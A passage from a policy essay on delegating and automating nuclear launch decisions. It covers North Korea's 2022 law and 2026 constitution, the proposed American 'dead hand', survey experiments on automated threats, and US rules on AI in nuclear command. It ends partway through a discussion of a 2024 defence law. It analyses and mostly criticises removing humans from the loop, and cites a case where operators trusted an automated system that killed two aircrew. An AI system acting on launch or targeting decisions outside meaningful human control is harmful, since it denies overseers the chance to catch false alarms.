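Because the letters are secret, a prime minister can order restraint without an adversary knowing. An adversary who knew would have less to fear from destroying London. When Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said in 2015 that he would never use nuclear weapons, General Nicholas Houghton, the head of the armed forces, said publicly that it would worry him if someone with that view came to power.

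### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has made its commitment public. On 8 September 2022 its parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, unanimously passed a law on nuclear policy, IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* reports, citing state media. The law replaced one from April 2013.

Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, according to the translation quoted in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*. It also creates a state nuclear forces command organisation to assist him. Kim appoints its members, and its role will probably remain nominal, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*.

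Under the article's last clause, if this command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as a response to decapitation strikes, which American and South Korean forces have rehearsed in joint exercises. South Korea has a published plan for conventional strikes on the North's leadership, called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation.

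The condition requires only that the command system be in danger, even if Kim is alive and the attack is not nuclear. As written, a conventional missile that landed near a command bunker in Pyongyang could meet it, so the threshold is much lower than Perimeter's. Other parts of the law set an even lower threshold, allowing nuclear use when an attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon".

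### What "automatically" could mean

Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, writing in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, thinks the clause probably describes a machine like Perimeter and calls it excessive to read predelegation into it. But he adds that much depends on North Korean technology, and that the country will probably try to build such a system in the long term. Even if his reading is right, the system may not have existed when the law was passed.

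"Automatically" could also mean "without further orders". The analyst Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, suggests that a senior official would have the task of authorising strikes if Kim were killed. The strike would be automatic in the same sense as the American response of the mid-1960s, with people carrying out what orders given in advance required.

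The National Defense University's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* considers a mixed system in which front-line units might receive some delegated authority over short-range weapons, while Kim kept an "automatic-style" structure for the longer-range ones. He would not then have to hand his most powerful weapons to subordinates. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) likewise treats the law as a balance between deterring an attack on Kim and preserving his personal control.

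The standing order is the more plausible reading for now. A machine would need sensors that could tell an attack on the command system from an accident or a power failure, and Lee himself describes North Korea's early warning as weak. It would also need links to the launchers that survived the attack. North Korea has been spreading its weapons across mobile platforms, and the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) notes that forces in remote areas could lose contact with the centre. Crews that lost contact would have to act on orders they already had. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a machine to make the launch decision for them.

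It is also possible that North Korea has done little to implement the clause. South Korean and American planners still cannot rule out some arrangement, and their uncertainty may be enough to deter a strike on Kim. The danger is that an officer takes the wording literally. An officer who lost contact with Pyongyang during a conventional air raid would have to guess whether the command system was "in danger", and the law demands an immediate strike if it is.

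### Changes from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the Assembly wrote nuclear policy into North Korea's constitution. According to Choi and Shin (2023), in *North Korea passes constitutional amendment to enshrine policy on nuclear weapon development*, the amendment commits the state to developing nuclear weapons to secure its existence and deter war. Kim called the policy permanent. The constitution still described his authority over the armed forces in general terms and did not separately mention authority over nuclear weapons.

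A later revision did deal with launch authority. The Assembly amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). South Korea's government released the text in early May, and North Korea published it only in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's post, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation.

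The Institute for the Study of War calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. Its commentary says the chairman "should" delegate, but its translation of the article uses "may", which leaves the choice to Kim. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also describes delegation as optional, and calls it highly probable that nothing has changed in practice, because plans for passing on authority in wartime have most likely existed for years. The two assessments could both be right, since a state can disclose an old plan for the first time.

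Some news coverage confused this constitutional article with the earlier nuclear law. In May 2026 Fox News reported an updated policy of automatic retaliation, but the wording it quoted closely matches the 2022 clause. Babel's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, despite its headline, correctly places the delegation clause in the constitution and the automatic strike in the nuclear law. North Korea has announced no change to Article 3 of that law.

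The constitutional clause makes a human chain of command more likely than it seemed in 2022, because Kim would not need to delegate authority to an organisation that a machine had replaced. But the clause could also fit a largely automated system like the Soviet one, in which leaders gave advance permission to people in a bunker and machines carried out most of the remaining steps.

### The three arrangements compared

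| | American instructions, 1959–60 | British letters | North Korean law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Secret for more than 20 years | Existence public, contents secret | Commitment public, mechanism secret |
| Evidence needed | For a nuclear attack on the United States, an authenticated attack and lost contact | Signs that the state has fallen, mainly prolonged silence | An attack that endangers the command system |
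| Judgement left to a person | Whether and how to respond, within limits | Whether the state has fallen; everything, if the letter leaves it to the commander | Unknown |
| Withdrawal | Lapses on contact with the president or a successor | A living prime minister's orders take precedence | At Kim's will, if he is alive and in contact |

The evidence required before retaliating differs largely because commanders have different amounts of time to gather it. The commander of a hidden British submarine can spend days listening for radio signals before he opens the safe that holds his instructions. American bombers on their runways in 1959 and North Korean launchers under air attack might not survive that long, so their commanders would have to accept weaker evidence or risk losing the weapons. Hiding these forces better would do more to slow the decision to retaliate than rewriting the instructions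 would.

The arrangements also differ in whom they were meant to influence. Eisenhower's instructions were secret, so their purpose was to ensure a response. North Korea's clause is meant mainly for readers in Seoul and Washington, so it has value even if nobody ever carries it out. The British letters serve both purposes, because their existence is public and nobody can count on them to order restraint.

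All these arrangements are easier to withdraw before a war than during one. An American commander's delegated authority ended when he reached the president, and he could still call back his bombers, but not a missile in flight. If a British commander wrongly concludes that his country is gone, the surviving government may be unable to reach him. In North Korea, the attack that triggers the clause could also cut off anyone trying to cancel it.

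### The four questions applied to each

In the American case, officials at the State Department and the Pentagon wrote the rule, and Eisenhower edited and approved it. He or any successor could change it by a new order without Congress, as Johnson did. Machines carried messages and, at most, supplied the warning. Responsibility was shared between a president who might be dead and a commander who, having used his own discretion, was easier to hold to account than an officer in Perimeter's bunker.

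In Britain, the prime minister alone writes the rule. The next prime minister replaces it within days of taking office, by convention rather than under any act of Parliament. No machine judges whether the state has fallen. The prime minister who wrote the letter is answerable in principle but would probably be dead, and the commander could point to the letter unless it had left the choice to him. Nor is there political accountability for unused letters, because officials burn or shred them. The legal position of those who sign and those who obey is a separate matter.

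North Korea's parliament adopted the 2022 law, but Kim decides what it adopts. Davenport doubts that a law from a largely symbolic legislature would keep the government from changing policy. The 2026 constitution weakens even the formal checks on Kim. He can veto the Assembly's laws, and 38 North notes that the Assembly can no longer remove him from office. He could change the rule in a day without changing the published text. How much he has left to machines is unknown, and nobody in the country can make him disclose it.

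## The proposal for an American dead hand and the credibility of automated threats

North Korea has announced automatic retaliation without explaining how it would work. The United States has no known counterpart to Perimeter, but two deterrence specialists, strategy instructor Adam Lowther and retired colonel Curtis McGiffin, have described how one could work and urged the government to consider it. They argue that a president may soon have too little time to respond to a nuclear attack. A separate argument from bargaining theory is that automating the decision makes a nuclear threat easier to believe. Survey experiments on British legislators and citizens have tested this argument, with mixed results.

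### The argument from shrinking time

In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that time to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, expect newer Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it further, a trend they call "attack-time compression". They quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and are hard to track, and a Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container.

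Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, pick the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions, the American system would in effect automate launch under attack, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons and could fire before any of them landed.

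Lowther and McGiffin were tentative about an American dead hand in their 2019 article. They also considered making American missiles mobile so that more would survive a first strike, attacking pre-emptively on intelligence warning, and stationing missiles near adversaries' borders to press them into arms control. They conceded that AI was "no panacea". A program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it cannot learn nuclear war that way. They wrote that their main concern was to have the problem of shrinking response time recognised, whichever solution the country chose.

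Lowther and McGiffin set out a more definite design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). After being elected, each president would work through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the processing of warning data and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would authorise whichever of the president's chosen responses most closely matched the attack. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

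Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on an assessment before it went any further, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using general AI and say the design withholds decision-making authority from AI. The president does choose the responses, but in automatic mode the software decides whether an attack is under way and which scenario it most resembles. A mistake about either could start a nuclear war.

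They make a better case for the peacetime conference. They point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time in a real attack. Rehearsing would help even if nobody built the automatic mode.

### Replies to the proposal

The most detailed reply, O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), came within a month. It examined the new Russian weapons one at a time and found that few of them reduce warning time. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long path, so it gives leaders more time, although they cannot tell where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten a port but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia wants these weapons mainly to get past American missile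 defences, which is how Vladimir Putin has described them. O'Brien does not separately address the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, the hardest case for his argument.

The American submarines at sea would survive even a much faster attack. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that a country with a secure second strike can "probably absorb some of these variations in speed" because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but a faster response would not stop warheads already in flight. It would mainly allow the United States to launch its silo-based missiles before they were hit, and perhaps destroy some enemy missiles not yet launched.

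Submarines protect the weapons but not the people who can order their use, so a decapitation strike might still leave crews waiting for an order. This is a more serious problem for the critics, but the United States already has airborne command posts and procedures for officers aboard them to take over. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the next presidential aircraft, or letters of last resort on the British model, none of which requires a person or a machine to decide within six minutes.

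The president's decision is also probably not the weakest part of the system. Software cannot respond to a cruise missile that the sensors have missed. When satellites detect a long-range missile launch, radars cannot see the missile until it rises above their horizon, however fast the software is. Sending the order and firing from a silo already take only a few minutes. The largest delay that automation could remove is the time the president spends deciding, which is also the last chance for someone to recognise a false alarm.

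O'Brien does want AI elsewhere in the system. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a known nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. If software had sorted the images, American leaders could have learned that nuclear warheads had probably reached Cuba when those leaders were still planning to invade. Faster analysis would have informed their decision without making it for them.

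The most important objection is that nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake. O'Brien expects the data to be least reliable when the system would be switched on. An adversary has a strong reason to feed false information to American sensors before a war, and conventional fighting could then destroy the satellites and communication links on which the software depends. A Go program, by contrast, always has accurate data on the position of every piece. Horowitz also points out that there has never been a real nuclear missile attack from which a warning algorithm could learn.

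Lowther and McGiffin's rule that algorithms must agree would catch mistakes peculiar to one algorithm, but several algorithms reading the same corrupted data could all make the same mistake. The rule also sends disagreements to a person, but after a decapitation strike there may be no one with authority to resolve them.

A human override may not help much either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses Perimeter alongside a 2003 incident in Iraq in which an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system but chose to trust it.

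The automatic mode would also conflict with American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review promised always to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president acts in advance, by choosing the responses and turning the system on. That would stretch "human in the loop" to cover a launch in which no living person knows whether an attack has happened.

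### Why giving up a choice can help

The case for automation rests on credibility as well as speed. A president whose country had just been destroyed would gain little by killing millions of people in another country, so an attacker might count on the president not to retaliate. Whether the threat is believable is a separate question from whether it is moral to threaten something that would be wrong to do.

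Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, set out the problem in a 1959 lecture. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a game in which the target of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish the target. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too. A target who knows this will expect the threatener to back down, and so will resist. Ellsberg lists four ways for a threatener to be believed: binding himself irrevocably, putting up something he would forfeit by backing down, making the target unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. Automated retaliation is an extreme case of the first.

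The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained how someone in an ordinary negotiation can become stronger by binding himself to give up an option. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he will not do it. A seller who sees the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

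The tactic works only if the commitment is irrevocable and the other side can see it. Schelling notes that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet, which would release the buyer from his commitment. Lowther and McGiffin's design has a similar weakness. If the president can switch the system back to manual, an adversary may resist and wait for the president to back down. Removing the switch would make the threat more believable, but nobody could then stop the system from firing by mistake.

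Both sides can also bind themselves at the same time. In Schelling's example, two people bargain by post, and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives. The offers are incompatible and neither person can back down, so no sale takes place. Two nuclear states could do the same with automated systems and conflicting red lines, and the result could be nuclear war.

Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, described an extreme version of the idea in a passage reproduced by Air & Space Forces Magazine. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States would destroy the Earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country. Barring coding errors, he writes, this would seem the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack. But according to a Hudson Institute summary, Kahn also thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents,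 and controllable. A doomsday machine does well on the first three criteria by sacrificing the last two.

Some critics doubt the whole approach. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) treats Schelling's work on bargaining as typical of an American habit of substituting technical fixes and military force for political insight and diplomacy. A commitment device works only if the adversary interprets it as intended, and Washington's misreading of Soviet missile plans in the 1970s shows that states can misinterpret each other.

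### A simple model of the bargain

A short calculation shows what an automated threat could gain and what it would risk. Let *p* be the probability, in the target's view, that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target resists. Let *L* be the target's loss if that happens, and *S* the value of what it would give up by yielding. A target that weighs these expected losses yields when

*p* × *L* > *S*

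The purpose of automation is to raise *p*. In the following example every number is invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of execution, as the target sees it (*p*) | 1% | 3% |
| Target's loss if the threat is carried out (*L*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss from resisting (*p* × *L*) | 10 | 30 |
| Value of what the target would give up (*S*) | 20 | 20 |
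| Target's choice | Resists | Yields |

The threatener also has to account for the risk of an accident. Let *a* be the chance per day that the machine launches by mistake, *T* the number of days it is on, and *C* the threatener's own loss from such a launch, including the enemy's retaliation. For small risks, the expected loss is roughly *a* × *T* × *C*. Suppose the threatener gains 20 units if the target yields, *C* is 1,000 and *a* is 0.1%. Each day then adds one unit of expected loss, which equals the gain after about 20 days.

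The threatener may also have misjudged the target. If the target resists anyway, a human leader could still back down, but the machine will fire as promised. Even a 1% chance of resistance raises the expected loss by another ten units, so the machine is now worth using for only about ten days.

The example also leaves out everyone else who would die, and nobody knows the true value of *a*. But it shows why a machine that a leader turns on for a short crisis differs from one that is always on. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is for crises, which keeps *T* small, though *a* is also likely to be highest during a crisis.

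The target of an automated threat responds to how likely it thinks a launch is, but the state making the threat bears the actual risk. That state would therefore do best if everyone believed it had an automated system when it did not. Adversaries know this, so they have reason to doubt any announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that a state is very unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the source code, because the code might show an enemy how to defeat the system.

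Automation should matter most where *p* starts out low. Few governments would count on the United States ignoring a massive nuclear attack on its own territory, so automation could add little to that threat except assurance that the order would get through. A threat to use nuclear weapons to defend conquered territory is much harder to believe. In principle, a dead hand therefore offers more to an aggressor than to a state that only wants to deter an attack on itself.

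### The Estonia experiments

The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, the same Horowitz who criticised the 2019 proposal, tested an aggressor's threat of this kind. For *Delegating Destruction* (2026), published in the journal *International Organization*, they registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments, two on members of the British public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs).

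The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, a computer would make the final decision, and Russian AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

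Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also estimated the chance that Russia would fire by mistake, and said whether they would support Britain in crossing the line, a measure of the threat's effectiveness.

The first study, in September 2023, divided 800 people between the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, gave 117 MPs this milder wording. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of automation compared with a human-controlled threat.

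| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

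In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it.

The MPs' answers do not fit Schelling's logic well. In his account, a machine makes the target more willing to yield by making the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to yield without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to explain to voters. In the model, this second explanation would lower *S*, the cost of yielding, and leave *p* unchanged.

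The result may also be partly chance, since nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten people. It was the only one of the three comparisons in which automation made a clear difference. MPs who read both versions could see what the researchers had changed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this seldom distorts survey answers much, but a larger sample of legislators would be more convincing.

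The 2025 preprint and the journal article report the same main findings, with small differences. The probability of an effect as large as the MPs' nine points occurring by chance is about 0.01 in the preprint and about 0.02 in the article. The preprint calls the scenario a relatively hard test of the theory, while the article calls it neither too hard nor too easy. The preprint also gives much more space to a third kind of threat, which the article moves to its appendix. Before reading about a nuclear threat, respondents read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons.

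This comparison suggests that Putin gained more from making the threat explicit than from automating it. In the first study, the share of the public who thought a nuclear launch more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat, whether human-controlled or automated. Among MPs, the explicit human-controlled threat accounted for about two-thirds of the total shift against crossing the line, and automating it accounted for the rest.

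The preprint also shows that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, caused a backlash among the British public, who saw Russia as more dangerous, became more willing to raise defence spending significantly and gave less support to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make this backlash worse, but they found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats. They think attitudes towards Russia were already too hostile to move much further. They did not ask MPs these questions. If the pattern holds, a state that has already decided to make an open nuclear threat would provoke little additional public backlash abroad by automating it.

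A target's fear of an accident could help or hurt the threatener. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a target who fears an accident may be more inclined to back down. But if the threatener would leave the machine on even after the target yields, the target faces the risk of an accident either way and has less reason to yield.

### What surveys can show about leaders

The experiments are better evidence of how people react to an automated threat than of how often such a threat would succeed. In the scenarios, respondents' own intelligence agencies told them that the machine existed and was running. Real leaders would rarely be that certain, and many would suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the threat can work if the target merely thinks the machine might be real. This is plausible, but they did not vary how certain respondents were, so their estimates are probably too high.

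MPs are closer to power than ordinary citizens, but most would have no part in such a decision. A prime minister would have intelligence briefings, military advice and allies to consult, and would have to live with the result. The preprint cites a review of 162 paired experiments by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found that elites and the public nearly always respond to a change of scenario in the same direction. But other researchers have found large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, and the MPs in this study differed from the public on credibility and accidents.

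Leaders' public statements are not a reliable guide either. In November 2024, weeks after the MPs had answered, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. The preprint presents its results as evidence against such assurances. But Starmer's statement was a commitment in Schelling's sense, since retreating from it would have damaged him politically. The experiments did not test how a target's own public commitments would change the contest.

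Schwartz and Horowitz also studied only the side being threatened. A leader who wanted to make an automated threat against Estonia's defenders would have to give up personal control of nuclear weapons, and they think most leaders would refuse. They describe the changes in attitude, 9 to 13 points, as "meaningful but modest", and advise NATO countries not to automate their own launch decisions. Their findings support the narrower conclusion that an aggressor might be tempted to automate a threat or pretend to have done so.

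The experiments give little support to the American proposal because they concern a threat meant to protect an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz think the logic might extend to long-term deterrence but leave that for future research.

### The four questions applied to the proposal

In Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president would choose the responses, but engineers would write much of the rule for selecting among them. They would decide what counts as an attack and how the software measures which scenario is "closest". Even an attack that resembled none of the scenarios would have a closest match, and the president might never have considered using that scenario's response for such an attack.

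A president could change the chosen responses at another conference and turn off the automatic mode at any time before it acted. Changing the algorithms would take longer and would depend on the engineers and contractors who maintained them. Neither article says what would happen to a former president's choices between an inauguration and the new president's first conference.

In automatic mode, the machine would detect and identify the attack, then select and authorise the response. By most accounts, Perimeter is less automated, because an officer in a bunker still sends the order.

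O'Brien quotes the line "a computer can never be held accountable" from a 1970s IBM training document and concludes that a computer should never make such a decision. A president who had switched the system on and survived would be easier to hold responsible than a dead Soviet leader. But he could say that he had approved a response to a real attack and that the software had reported one that did not exist. The engineers could answer that they had never chosen to put the system in automatic mode.

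## How the United States makes its rules

The Pentagon promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would break that promise. Presidents, defense officials and members of Congress have written or proposed other rules on AI in nuclear command, and President Trump has withdrawn one of them. No single office decides what AI may do in American NC3. Only the president can order a launch, but the information a president sees before deciding depends on the officers who set the system's requirements, the officials who buy its parts and the bodies that inspect them.

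### Four kinds of power

The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons rests on Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. No statute spells out that the president alone holds this power. Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the ordinary chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the combatant commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. The nuclear procedure does not require the secretary's consent. Eisenhower did not need an act of Congress to delegate launch authority to his commanders.

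STRATCOM sets the operational requirements, meaning what the system must be able to do and how fast. Its commander has the general powers of a combatant commander under section 164 and also leads what the Pentagon calls the NC3 enterprise, with a dedicated center to coordinate it. The Senate confirms each commander under section 601, and it confirmed Richard Correll, a Navy officer, in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported by the Joint Staff, advises on military requirements under section 153 but commands no forces.

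STRATCOM buys little of the equipment it depends on. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, an office that section 133b establishes, oversees purchasing. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force run most of the programs with money from Congress, and contractors do much of the engineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) counts more than 200 separate acquisition programs in the network. Hays complains that too many organisations share responsibility for modernising it, even with STRATCOM in the lead.

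Oversight is even more scattered. Congress created a council in section 171a to oversee the communications system that serves national leaders, including NC3. Its members include the under secretaries for policy and acquisition, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the STRATCOM commander, so many of them run parts of the system they oversee. A separate Nuclear Weapons Council, under section 179, coordinates work on warheads with the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, under section 139, checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions. Outside the Pentagon, the Government Accountability Office audits programs for Congress, which controls their funding.

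| Power | Who holds it | Main legal basis | What it can decide about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch authority | The president | Article II of the Constitution | Whether an order, given now or in advance, depends on a machine |
| Operational requirements | STRATCOM, with advice from the Joint Staff | Title 10, sections 153 and 164 | Which tasks need faster or better software |
| Design and purchase | Acquisition officials, the services, contractors | Title 10, section 133b; the services' duty to equip forces | Which models to buy and where to connect them |
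| Oversight | Councils, surety inspectors, testers, auditors, Congress | Title 10, sections 139, 171a and 179; Congress's power over spending | Whether a system passes inspection, and what the Pentagon must disclose |

AI can enter nuclear command and control without anyone making a decision about launch authority. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. If it discarded a real missile or kept a false track, the mistake could affect the confidence level that warning officers report to the president. The Space Force and its contractor would have made the choices that led to the mistake, and the president might not have known the program existed.

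### Surety certification

Nuclear surety is the inspection regime closest to the weapons. Its rules and tests are meant to keep them safe, secure and under authorised control. The Pentagon's current instruction on surety, number 3150.02, dates from December 2024. The program's long-standing standards require positive measures against accidental nuclear explosions, deliberate arming or launch without proper authority, inadvertent arming or launch, and theft or loss.

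Before software can control or connect to a nuclear weapon, the responsible military service has to certify that the software's design meets safety criteria. The Air Force has a manual devoted to this. Later changes to the software can require another certification, which makes updates slow and expensive but gives inspectors a fixed version to examine.

A learned model fits this process poorly. It has no written rules for inspectors to read, so they can only sample its behaviour, and retraining it on new data may change that behaviour everywhere at once. The Pentagon could freeze the model between inspections, but it would then miss the improvements from retraining that made a learned model attractive.

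Surety standards also concentrate on what could arm, launch or release a weapon. A program that summarises satellite data for a general is not connected to any warhead, so it could pass every test against accidental launch even though its summaries could help persuade a president to order a launch.

### The promise of 2022

The Nuclear Posture Review is a public statement of nuclear policy that recent administrations have usually issued once each. In the 2022 edition, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the steps that carry out an order to the warnings and advice that reach a president before a decision.

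But the review did not list the critical actions, so an official could argue that filtering radar tracks is not one of them. It also did not define what a person has to do to be in the loop.

A posture review is not legally binding, and a later administration can replace or ignore it. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, repeated the human-in-the-loop promise in the same terms to Congress in March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. A year later Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told senators that he did not plan a formal new review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* quotes him as calling the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". He was referring to the 2018 review, which predates that promise.

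The United States still makes this promise, at least on paper. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a national report that the Trump administration submitted in May 2026 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the report, the United States would in all cases keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

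This version leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to". That could widen the promise, because nobody has to decide any more which actions are critical, or narrow it, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The 2022 text required a person for every critical action. Diplomats may simply have shortened the sentence, but it is the most recent official wording, and it still covers advice, as the older text did.

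The Pentagon's policy office and STRATCOM have carried out a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead of a posture review (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Colby and Correll previewed its results in August 2026. The review will recommend adding limited options for using nuclear weapons below the strategic level, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) expects changes to the guidance on nuclear employment to follow. More options mean more plans to write, compare and keep current, and STRATCOM hopes to speed up this work with AI.

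### The 2024 ban and its withdrawal

The Biden administration went further in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential order on AI in national security. The White House issued it with a classified annex and a public companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

The framework turned the 2022 promise into a prohibition. Its list of AI uses that agencies were not to pursue included removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. For other uses with a high potential impact, it required agencies to assess risks, test systems and train operators. It did not define which nuclear actions were critical, but unlike the posture review, it was an instruction to agencies.

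On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". The new text does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it, since the Biden memorandum ordered its creation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet published with the order, calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights.

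The public text of the new memorandum does not contain the word "nuclear". It directs agencies to adopt advanced models quickly and to ensure that the models are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A system could meet that definition with a human only on the loop, able to intervene but not required to approve each action.

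The memorandum's definition of the chain of command, by contrast, describes a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority. A Pentagon lawyer could use this to argue that a machine cannot be a link in that chain. But it would be a weak basis for banning automated launch authorisation, since the definition mainly explains a term used elsewhere in the document.

The memorandum also called for a classified annex by 3 September 2026, which could contain a nuclear rule as strict as the old one. Ending the framework removed the only public order that set out in plain terms what agencies must not do. But it did not amount to permission to automate a launch, because only weeks earlier the administration had restated its promise to keep a human in the loop.

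### Section 1638, word by word

Congress had by then passed its own rule, Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorisation act, a yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. The section took effect in December 2024 and has two parts (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

In a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, legislators welcome AI as a way to strengthen strategic communications and early-warning networks and to make planning more efficient. They add that "particular care" is necessary to keep AI from making the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

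The second part is a statement of national policy. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and the section names three ways in which it might:

- through the functioning of weapons systems;
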